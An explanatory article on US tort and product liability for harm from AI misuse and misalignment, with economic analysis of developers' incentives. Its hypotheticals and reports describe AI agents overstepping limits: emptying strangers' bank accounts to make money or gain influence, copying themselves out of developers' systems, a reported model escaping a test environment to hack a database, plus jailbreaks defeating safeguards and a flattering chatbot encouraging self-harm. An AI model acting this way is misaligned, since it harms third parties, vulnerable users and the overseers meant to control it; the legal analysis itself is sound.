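# Tort and product liability for AI misuse and for harm from misaligned AI

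## What a victim must prove, and how misuse differs from misalignment

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue for money or a court order when someone wrongfully injures them. Typical cases involve car crashes and botched operations. In the last few years, American courts have begun to hear tort suits against companies that train AI models. Some of these suits concern harm that a person did with a model's help, and others concern harm that nobody asked the model to do. The United States has few rules that a developer must satisfy before releasing a model, so the threat of a lawsuit is for now one of the main legal pressures on developers to be careful. People disagree about how strong that pressure is and whether it covers the worst things a model could do.

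The developer trains the model, a deployer offers it in a service, and a user gives it instructions. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is for the models behind ChatGPT. The injured person may be the user or a third-party victim, meaning someone who was neither a customer nor a user of the model.

In a case of misuse, a user might tell an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself) to break into strangers' bank accounts and empty them, and the agent does it. In a case of misalignment, the user might only ask the agent to make some money, and the agent chooses to do so by emptying the accounts. The account holders lose the same amount either way. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, put scenarios like these to volunteers in psychology experiments. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan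 and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, thought it plausible that existing law would make a developer who had failed to guard against the second kind of theft pay for it.

### What tort law is for

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law compensates people for wrongful injuries, deters conduct that might cause them, and sometimes punishes the wrongdoer. Deterrence matters for AI because, according to the law professor Weil in *The limits of liability* (2024), developers and their customers collect most of the gains from more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who had no say in the matter. Damages move some of the cost of harm back to the developer, and a developer that expects to pay them has a reason to spend money on prevention.

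Most American tort law is state law, and judges made most of it case by case. States can therefore reach different answers on the same facts. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect this to happen with AI misuse because it has already happened with gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

### Negligence

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a book-length law review article, concludes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. The plaintiff (the person who sues) ordinarily has to prove duty, breach, factual cause, legal cause and damage, each as more likely true than not.

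The plaintiff must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of reasonable care. This does not require a contract, because a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. An account holder's claim does not fail merely because they had never heard of the developer.

Breach means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Judges and juries look at what careful firms in the industry do, at expert opinion, and at any safety statute the defendant violated. After the first theft, a plaintiff would want to know whether the developer had trained the model to refuse requests for help with hacking and monitored its use for signs of crime. After the second, it would be more useful to know whether the developer had tested what its agent does when given an open-ended goal and access to the internet.

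For factual cause, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, not just that it would not have happened without the model. If a developer carelessly skipped a test that any careful competitor would have run, but the test would not have revealed the agent's tendency to steal, the plaintiff loses. In the first theft, the developer can also argue that a determined thief would have succeeded with another company's model or with none. The victim must first find out that a model was involved, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password was stolen may never learn this.

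Legal cause, also called proximate cause, limits how far a defendant's responsibility extends. The connection between breach and injury must be direct enough, as a matter of public policy, and a defendant is typically liable only for injuries it could reasonably have foreseen. In the first theft, the developer will argue that the criminal's act is a superseding cause, a later act that breaks the legal link between breach and injury. Courts increasingly accept that argument only where the defendant could not have foreseen the crime. The second theft involves no human criminal, so the dispute is about whether the developer could have foreseen that an agent given an innocent instruction would commit a crime. Judges apply foreseeability flexibly, and they sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair.

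The last element is damage of a kind that the law recognises. Courts readily hear negligence claims over bodily injury and damaged property, but they are much less willing to hear claims over pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury to the victim's body or property. Ramakrishnan notes that this reluctance might complicate a claim over funds stolen from a bank, as in the bank accounts example. In a starker case he describes, a negligent developer's AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. A human who did that would have committed a tort, but the agent is not a legal person, and under existing doctrine the developer had no duty to protect the customer from a purely financial loss. The customer therefore has nobody to sue. If either agent had wrecked the bank's computers, the developer's duty would be in much less doubt.

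Some harms never become tort claims. If people use models to flood an election with false stories, the damage may be serious, but it is hard to show that any particular plaintiff was injured.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove cause and damage but not breach, meaning that the defendant was careless. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives two examples: a person hit by rubble from a nearby dynamite blast and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger can both recover, even if the blaster or the neighbour took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this rule for activities they judge abnormally dangerous. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and how common it is. Developing the most powerful models could conceivably qualify, but courts rarely add to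 the activities they treat this way.

Product liability is a separate body of rules that makes sellers liable for harm from defective products. The plaintiff must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. One justification is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the injured person can.

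What counts as a defect varies by state, but many courts follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It lists three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the seller is liable no matter how careful the seller was. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, illustrates this with a 2007 Texas case. The driver of a nearly new Ford pickup blamed a crash on a rear axle that had come loose, and a jury awarded him $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck differed from Ford's specifications.

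A design defect is a flaw in the whole product line. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff proves one by showing that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product is not reasonably safe without it. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn, where reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

AI models fit these categories unevenly. Ramakrishnan thinks that flaws such as an agent's tendency to steal when asked to make money are probably design defects. Every copy of the model has the same tendency, though it resembles a manufacturing defect in that the agent departs from what its developer wanted. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff would need to point to a safer design, such as an agent that must ask its user before it moves money. A warning that the agent may break the law if left unsupervised might have prevented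 the second theft, but not the first, where the user wanted the law broken.

Courts also haven't settled whether a model is a product. They have typically treated software as a service, according to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, but a federal trial court treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Even if other courts follow *Garcia*, product liability covers only products that someone sells or distributes commercially, so it would not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. Product liability is called "strict", but a jury that has to decide whether an alternative design was reasonable is doing something close to deciding whether the developer was careless. Some states use a stricter test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

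### Damages

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's actual loss. A defendant who carelessly causes $3,000 of property damage may have to pay $3,000, and a plaintiff may also recover for pain and suffering, which is harder to value. Courts add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, only for outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk to other people. A developer who was merely careless would therefore owe only compensatory damages. Both statutes and the Constitution can limit the amount of punitive damages.

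### Misuse, misalignment and the cases between

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals, or uses means, that neither its developer nor its user intended. The first theft is misuse and the second is misalignment, although only the means were unintended in the second, since making money was the user's own aim. Carro and Lagnado also tested a version in which the goal is unintended too. In that version, the agent works out that money would increase its influence over society and hacks bank accounts to get it.

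Engineers distinguish misuse from misalignment a little differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who has bad intent. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. They read "knowingly" so broadly that it includes a bias the system picked up in training. They call it a mistake when a system does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needed maintenance. The distinction is useful to them because ordinary testing deals well with mistakes but less well with adversaries.

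This distinction is less useful to a court, because the elements of negligence concern the developer's care, and a plaintiff need not prove what the model knew. Ramakrishnan compares this with cases about human error, which judges decide without having to explain how the brain works. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses a grouping that is more useful to lawyers. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, and counts both unreliable output and loss of control as malfunctions.

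Many cases fall between the two thefts. Suppose a user in despair talks for weeks with a chatbot that flatters him, agrees with his darkest thoughts and eventually encourages him to harm himself. This looks closer to misalignment than misuse, though the user's own state of mind is part of the cause. He did not set out to use the chatbot as a weapon, and the developer did not want it to behave this way. But the developer may have trained for a milder form of this behaviour, because training on people's ratings can reward a model for telling them what they want to hear.

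A small change in the facts makes the case against the developer much weaker. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability, obtains information about suicide, and later uses it to kill himself. The chatbot answered a reasonable question, and Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. In the earlier conversation, by contrast, the chatbot's conduct is itself strong evidence that something went wrong at the developer.

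Misuse and misalignment can also occur together. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers.

### Where the harm comes from and how large it is

Whether a harm comes from misuse or misalignment is separate from how large it is. Either can cause small or catastrophic harm, though people often associate misuse with ordinary crime and misalignment with the end of the world.

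| | Harm that the developer could pay for | Harm too large for any developer to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | A user orders an agent to empty bank accounts | A terrorist uses a model's help to make and release a deadly virus |
| **Misalignment** | A user asks an agent to make money, and it empties bank accounts | A model, on nobody's instructions, steals or kills on a vast scale |

The misalignment cell on the left now has a real example. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into another company's online database. A court could deal with harm of that size.

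Weil calls the risks in the right-hand column uninsurable, meaning that the harm would be so large that nobody could enforce an award of compensation for it. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the part of an award beyond its assets neither reaches the victims nor deters the company. The company is judgment-proof for that part. Judges may add to the shortfall, since they sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

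Both catastrophic misuse and catastrophic misalignment belong in this column. Ramakrishnan writes that paying for all the harm from some misuse scenarios, or from the worst malfunctions, would bankrupt even the richest developers. No biological attack carried out with a model's help is on the public record, but OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misuse and misalignment both carry a risk of catastrophe, and that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. If they are right, a developer that uses those techniques could reduce its exposure for misalignment (the table's bottom row) while increasing its exposure for misuse (the top row).

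Better rules about superseding causes or defective designs would help victims in the left-hand column, where the defendant can pay for the harm, but most victims in the right-hand column would still go unpaid, whether misuse or misalignment caused the harm. Which column a harm belongs in also depends on the defendant, since a theft that Google could pay for out of a week's revenue might bankrupt a start-up.

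## Economic theory: when the threat of damages makes a developer careful

Economists treat liability as a price on harm, and they can work out with fairly simple arithmetic how much a company that expects to pay damages would spend on prevention.

### The Hand formula

The arithmetic goes back to a 1947 case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* The *Anna C* had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor with nobody on board, and the court had to decide whether her owner should have kept an attendant there. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. If the burden was smaller, an owner who skipped the precaution was negligent. Economists apply this Hand formula to one precaution at a time, so that a precaution is worth taking if

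*cost of the precaution < cut in the probability of harm × size of the harm*

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates this with an accident that would cause a loss of 100 and an injurer who can choose among three levels of care.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost to society (care plus expected harm) | Cost to the injurer under negligence |
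|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, while going from moderate to high care costs another 3 and reduces it by only 2. A developer that took the right amount of care would therefore still cause some accidents.

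Under strict liability the injurer pays for all the harm, so its own costs are the same as society's and it chooses moderate care. Under negligence it pays for accidents only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires moderate care, the injurer chooses moderate care, because that costs it 3, while taking less care would cost it 15.

Shavell assumes that the injurer knows these probabilities and can pay for the harm, and that courts measure care without error. The first assumption is hard to justify for AI, because nobody has a table like this for an agent that might start stealing when a user asks it to make money.

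### What the firm would actually pay

A real developer will often pay for less than the harm it causes, because some victims will never sue or will lose, and because it cannot pay out more than it has. Its own comparison is therefore

*cost of the precaution < cut in probability × chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and its assets*

If only one victim in four could win damages, a precaution would save the developer a quarter of what it saved society, even if the developer could pay every claim.

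Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how being unable to pay full damages changes behaviour. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might then spend too little on running it safely, because it can lose only its $100 million. So there are two problems, too much of the risky activity and too little care while doing it. In AI, the first would mean training or releasing models when it would be better not to.

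The shortage of care is less severe under negligence. If the injurer in the table has assets of only 50, then under strict liability taking no care costs it 7.5 (15% of 50) and moderate care costs it 8 (3 for the care plus 10% of 50), so it takes no care. Under negligence, moderate care costs it only 3, so it takes moderate care. With these numbers, negligence leads any injurer with assets above 20 to take moderate care, while strict liability does so only for those with assets above 60. Shavell proved more generally that, under negligence, injurers take the right amount of care once their assets pass a threshold that is lower than the harm.

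This advantage may be smaller in court. The careless injurer in the table pays for every accident, including those that moderate care would not have prevented. A real plaintiff has to show that the breach caused the accident, and moderate care would have prevented only 5 of every 15 accidents. If courts could tell which ones, negligence would give the injurer no stronger reason for care than strict liability does. Using more realistic versions of Shavell's model, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that negligence may even lead to less care than strict liability.

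Negligence liability also doesn't discourage excessive activity. A firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so even a very rich developer could release a model whose remaining risks outweigh its benefits and leave victims to bear the losses.

Shavell made two other simplifications. He did not distinguish individuals from firms, though he later wrote that many, though not all, of his conclusions about individuals should carry over to firms (Shavell 2005). He also treated care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, a firm close to bankruptcy may spend too much on it, because some of that money would otherwise go to its victims. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that this cannot happen with precautions that only limit the damage. It can happen with precautions that make an accident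 less likely, but the effect matters less the rarer the accident, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

### Two hypothetical harms

The following figures are invented, and they assume that a court would certainly hold the developer liable. The developer has $500 billion in assets.

In the first case, criminals could misuse a model to do $2 billion of damage, and a better filter on what the model will help with would cut the chance of this by 1 percentage point. The filter is worth 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, to society. If the developer is liable for the whole harm and can afford to pay for it, the filter is worth the same $20 million to the developer, so liability gives it the right incentive to add the filter.

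In the second case, the harm is a $10 trillion catastrophe, and a precaution would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society. The developer can lose only $500 billion, so the precaution is worth 0.1% of that to the developer, or $500 million. The developer would therefore refuse to buy a precaution that costs between $500 million and $10 billion, even though it would be worth the cost to society.

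The developer still has some incentive in the second case, and $500 million would pay for a lot of safety work. But its incentive stops growing once the harm passes $500 billion, so it would pay no more to avoid a $10 trillion catastrophe than a $500 billion one. It would also pay nothing for a precaution that halved the damage to $5 trillion without making the catastrophe less likely, since it would lose everything either way. This is worrying if the main use of emergency measures, such as a reliable way to shut down an escaped model, is to limit the damage after something has gone wrong.

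If a catastrophe were so bad that no court survived, the developer could not be held liable, so its expected damages would be zero however large its assets. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the general difficulty an "extreme judgment-proof problem", because there may be hardly anyone left to hold to account after such an event. He adds that governments would also be judgment-proof if humanity's survival were at stake, so a promise of public compensation would not help. The developer's managers would presumably still have a reason to be careful, since they would want to stay alive, but tort law does not create that reason.

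One partial answer is that a measure that prevents a catastrophe may also prevent smaller harms, which the developer will count when it decides whether to pay for the measure. Trout's 2025 article makes a similar point about disasters that insurers could cover and disasters that nobody could. Weil proposes using this overlap by having courts award extra damages for small harms that nearly became catastrophes. Neither the overlap nor the extra damages would help with a danger that causes no smaller harms first.

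### Precautions that a court can check

A court that applies negligence can only require precautions it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. A court would struggle to find this out, so it will usually leave mirror-checking out of the standard of care, and a driver who thinks only about liability has no reason to check. Under strict liability, the driver pays for the crash whatever caused it, and so has a reason to look.

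A court can check a developer's filters against misuse relatively easily, by comparing what the model refused to do with what competitors' models refused at the time. Alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, is harder to check, because a court would have to decide how much research a careful developer does and whether more of it would have changed what the model in question did. A developer that wanted to protect itself from negligence claims would therefore tend to choose a better filter over a research project that prevented just as much harm.

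This is an inference from Shavell's theory, not a finding about real companies, and it has limits. A court could easily check some precautions against misalignment, such as whether a developer tested an agent before release or whether the test computers were connected to the internet. Courts would mostly have difficulty judging research whose results nobody could have predicted.

Product liability does little to solve this, because a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must usually point to a safer design, and a safer design for a misaligned model may not exist until somebody has done the research. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI's complexity can make the facts of a negligence case too unclear for a plaintiff to prove anything, and treats liability without proof of fault as a workable alternative. In Shavell's terms, that would restore the incentive to take precautions that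 courts cannot see, though it would not help with harm that the developer cannot pay for.

### Research that rivals can copy

Even a strictly liable developer with unlimited assets would spend too little on some kinds of safety research, because some of the benefits go to other companies. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Weil's explanation is that many companies can use the same idea, and it is hard for a company to use an idea while keeping it secret. Suppose a $100 million project would save each of five developers $40 million in expected damages. The project is worth $200 million in total, but no developer will pay $100 million to save $40 million, and each would rather wait for another to do it.

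Liability does make this problem easier to solve. Trout observes in a 2024 paper that without liability, countless potential victims would have to jointly pay for the research, while with it only a few developers need to agree. Each developer could contribute $20 million to the project and still come out ahead, though fierce competitors might not make such a deal.

The shortage of safety research should be worst for exploratory work. Developers have put great effort into refining methods that train models on people's ratings, which remain central to the models they sell. Trout doubts that they have the same reason to pay for new ways of building AI systems that are safe by design, because the costs come early, the results are uncertain and rivals can use whatever works. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers thought safety research should get higher priority. That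 is some evidence of a shortage, but the survey measured opinions rather than spending, and it cannot separate spillovers from other reasons a company might neglect safety.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Trout separates product accidents, which harm the company's customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million. In a large product accident, a coding agent might put a bug into a customer's main computer platform and shut it down. His example of a large non-product accident is a model that copies itself to outside computers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

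Liability is less necessary for product accidents, where the people hurt are the developer's own customers. Customers who get hurt can leave, and those who expect to get hurt will pay less, so a developer loses money on a dangerous product even if nobody sues. For example, a company that stopped its models from making things up would win business from its rivals. This incentive is weaker when customers cannot tell how safe a product is, and Trout's review of the economic literature finds that liability can help in that case. But the evidence he reviews is mixed, and some studies find that more liability has little or no effect on product safety.

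Strangers cannot put this kind of pressure on a developer. If an agent empties a stranger's bank account, the victim has no subscription to cancel. In cases of misuse, the market may even discourage precautions, since the customer is the wrongdoer and honest customers may dislike a filter that sometimes refuses reasonable requests. Trout's categories cover accidents, not deliberate attacks, but most victims of criminal misuse will be strangers to the developer.

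Liability is most necessary for large harms to third parties, but these include the harms that developers are least likely to be able to pay for.

### Could the biggest developers pay?

To test whether AI developers are judgment-proof in practice, Trout asked whether each company could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using finances from mid-2025, he thought it extremely unlikely that such a bill would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, each of which had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. He thought it quite plausible that the bill would bankrupt start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere.

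It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid a $20 billion judgment. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but it was losing billions of dollars a year, and most of its assets were ideas and staff, which are hard to sell. It might have raised the money from investors, or they might have abandoned it. Both companies have grown so much since then that a judgment of that size now looks much easier to survive.

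Trout concluded that the race for market share and the spillovers from research distort developers' incentives more than judgment-proofness does. He doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if the law required their companies to keep $20 billion in cash at all times. Protection against a rare disaster, he argues, wins few customers. He also argues that a company's owners fear losing its future profits as well as its current assets. This fear can make them more careful than Shavell's model predicts if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of ruin. It can make them less careful if they are more afraid of falling behind competitors, as Trout suspects many start-ups are.

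This conclusion is consistent with the $10 trillion example. The $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, not on how much harm a model might do, and every one of these companies would be judgment-proof against $10 trillion. Trout gives good reason to think that the largest developers could pay for quite serious harms, so that weak incentives in that range must have other causes, but he does not measure how large any of those causes are. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and in his article he favours making developers buy insurance, though he says the company did not fund the research.

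### Passing liability on through fees

The comparison above covers only one firm, but the developer and the deployer are often different companies, and courts or legislators have to decide which of them pays. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual economic view that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

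In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), Tsoy reaches a different answer for a market in which a single provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using it as a customer service chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over a fee. The firms then decide how much further safety training to pay for and compete for customers. At first Tsoy assumes that only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still has some reason to invest, because firms will pay more for a safer model. But it may invest too little, because its training benefits every firm and bargaining leaves it with only part of that benefit.

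Tsoy then makes the provider liable too, and has the provider and the firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and safety spending and profits do not change.

New liability, on top of what the firms already bear, does change safety spending, but it could go either way. In Tsoy's equations, spending rises and falls with the product

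*(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)*

Here 1 is the most any customer would pay for the firm's product, *a* is the firm's costs with a perfectly trained model, and *w* is the cost of running the model. The accident costs that more training would reduce are *b* for the firm and *bₚ* for the provider. The provider's new liability for accidents that no amount of training would prevent is *aₚ*. Liability for preventable accidents increases spending by raising the second bracket. Liability for unpreventable ones lowers the first bracket, because it makes the business less profitable and so reduces the incentive to invest in it.

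Some invented numbers show both effects. Suppose *a* + *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.01, so the product starts at 0.005. New liability with *bₚ* = 0.01 and *aₚ* = 0 doubles the product to 0.01, and safety spending rises. New liability with *bₚ* = 0.001 and *aₚ* = 0.1 reduces it to 0.0044, and safety spending falls. If a court made developers pay for harm they could not have prevented, they might therefore do slightly less safety work. The model might also be used less and so cause fewer accidents, which is what Shavell would want if the activity was too risky to be worthwhile.

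Tsoy's result about shifting liability between the provider and the firm depends on both being able to pay and on their having a contract through which one can compensate the other. It would not hold if the firm were a start-up with few assets. Making only the start-up liable would leave much of the harm uncompensated, and shifting liability to a richer developer would increase the total damages the two expect to pay. The result would also not hold for a thief who uses a model to rob strangers, since the developer has no realistic way to charge him in advance for the harm he is planning. The usual view seems right in both cases.

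Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that safety training never makes a model less useful, and that accidents become steadily rarer as training data grows. These assumptions suit harms such as rude answers and bad advice about cancelling a booking, but not a single enormous accident, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis. The paper contains no data on real companies, so it cannot show how much liability developers pass on, if any.

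## Legal doctrine on harm by people who misuse a model

When a thief uses an AI agent to empty strangers' bank accounts, the account holders could sue him, but he may be hard to find or may have spent the money. They could also sue the developer, claiming that it carelessly gave him the means to rob them.

### Whether the developer owes strangers a duty

The general duty of reasonable care favours victims because it extends to strangers and, according to Ramakrishnan, covers the risk of enabling a criminal. But judges can exempt whole classes of cases, and they have often done so for ordinary commerce. Courts are reluctant to let juries second-guess every decision to put up a roadside display that may distract drivers, or to sell a car to someone who may drive badly. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers have no duty to find out whether a customer has a valid driving licence.

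Supplying an AI model is sometimes much like selling a car. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that the beginner later breaks into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable simply because it released the model. At the other extreme, the Florida Supreme Court held in *United States v. Stevens* (2008) that whoever keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. An agent that will empty bank accounts on request is far less dangerous than anthrax, but it is closer to that case than the programming tutor is, because the capability is harmful in itself and a developer that runs the model on its own computers can still control who uses it.

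Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the general-purpose models they are built on. Ramakrishnan considers it indefensible that developers should never be liable for misuse, though he thinks courts may need to limit developers' duty in many settings.

Developers have tried to narrow the question to whether they must warn anyone. American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from dangers one did not create, though there are exceptions, such as for a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI has relied on this rule in suits over two mass shootings. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the suit over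 a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it denied having a psychotherapist's special duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

A plaintiff can answer that the developer itself created the danger by releasing a model without adequate safeguards. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, reasoned similarly. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, explain that she found a duty because the company had allegedly created a foreseeable risk it could control. That case involved no criminal third party, so it gives the account holders only indirect support.

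Courts are also reluctant to compensate the account holders because their loss is purely financial, an obstacle that victims of violence don't face. Courts usually make an exception only where a special relationship connects the victim to the defendant. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, for instance, accountants who had carelessly audited a client's books owed nothing to a lender who relied on their report. To address this, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person did them. He rejects a broader duty to avoid enabling fraud because it would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a student committed crimes online. The narrower duty would seem to cover an agent that breaks into bank accounts, but courts have yet to adopt it.

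### When the crime breaks the chain

If a court finds a duty, the developer will next argue that the theft was a superseding cause that it could not have foreseen. AI companies are badly placed to argue this because, as Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, experts have publicly warned about serious misuse and many developers acknowledge the danger.

An older rule in the Restatement makes the superseding-cause argument even harder to win. If the likelihood of a crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct negligent, the crime does not relieve the defendant of liability. A hotel that leaves a guest's lock broken cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar, because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Similarly, the reason to train an agent to refuse to rob banks is that somebody may ask it to, so a developer that skipped this training can hardly argue that the person who asked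 was a superseding cause.

The developer has a better argument if the thief did something the developer's safeguards were never meant to stop. Suppose he asks only for help writing polite letters, then uses them to charm a bank clerk into handing over passwords. The developer had no particular reason to make the model refuse, and the crime is not the kind of risk that would have made releasing the model careless.

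Thieves may also use a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that only a sophisticated jailbreak should relieve the developer of liability, because otherwise a company could install weak safeguards and then blame whoever got past them. This seems right in principle but would be hard to apply. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, though the best safeguards took longer and more skilful attacks to defeat. Developers can therefore always foresee that someone will succeed. A jury would have to decide how hard a reasonable safeguard should be to defeat, perhaps by comparing the model with its competitors.

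The account holders must still prove factual cause, but courts sometimes relax this requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that a jury may infer that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it raised the chance of that kind of accident. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may need similar reasoning when, for example, it is unclear whether a cyberattacker could have carried out the attack without the model. This would help plaintiffs who can prove a glaring failure much more than those who can prove only a small lapse.

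### Foreseeable misuse and safer designs

A product liability claim concerns the model rather than the developer's conduct. Sellers must design for foreseeable uses of a product, including misuse. For example, a chair maker can foresee that people will stand on its chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone doing this, the maker has a weak defence in arguing that the chair was meant for sitting.

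Plaintiffs have a harder case when the misuse is a crime, because a product is often useful to criminals for the same reason it is useful to everyone else. A car is not defective just because a robber can use it to escape. Courts have also refused to treat selling a gun as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make the seller strictly liable, because they see the danger as coming from improper use rather than from the sale. (A federal statute separately protects gun makers from most suits over crimes.) The account holders therefore need to show that a different design would have hindered the thief and kept the model useful to other people.

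To illustrate this test with invented figures, suppose that thieves use an agent to steal $5 million a year. A filter that costs $1 million a year would prevent $4 million of this, but it would also refuse some requests from honest security testers, costing them $2 million. The filter prevents more harm than its total cost of $3 million, so it is a reasonable alternative design, and the agent is arguably defective without it. A stricter filter might prevent another $500,000 of theft but cost honest users another $3 million, so its absence would not be a defect.

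A jury won't have figures this exact, but a plaintiff can point to rival models that had a better filter and that customers still found useful. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have recently heard suits against makers of other products for failing to install reasonable safeguards against misuse.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a seller is liable even if it was careful. This would rarely help victims of misuse, because an agent that is good enough with computers to rob a bank may have been trained on adequate data.

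The test is especially hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) for anyone to download. A criminal with modest technical skill can retrain such a model to refuse nothing, and the developer cannot monitor that use or stop it. The only safer design may be to keep the weights private. But open release also helps people who defend computer systems or study AI safety, and Ramakrishnan expects it to sometimes do more good than harm, even when a model is good at hacking. A court that ignored those benefits would come close to treating the release of weights as a defect in itself.

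### How safeguards become evidence

A developer that keeps its weights private has many more ways to limit misuse. It can train the model to refuse, scan requests for suspicious patterns, have staff review them, check a user's identity before unlocking risky capabilities, and close accounts. Ramakrishnan judges these measures imperfect but substantial.

Once careful companies adopt a safeguard, plaintiffs can cite it to show that the safeguard was possible. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following the standards helps a company's defense but is not conclusive, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that custom will not protect a company if the whole industry behaves unreasonably.

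A company's own later improvements are less useful to plaintiffs. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from proving negligence or a defect with improvements the company made after the injury. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make them. The plaintiff may still use the improvements to show that a precaution was feasible, if the company disputes that.

Either side in a lawsuit can use the record of what a safeguard did. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the Tumbler Ridge shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI offers this as evidence that the model behaved well. The plaintiffs could reply that so many refusals to one person gave OpenAI good reason to look into her account.

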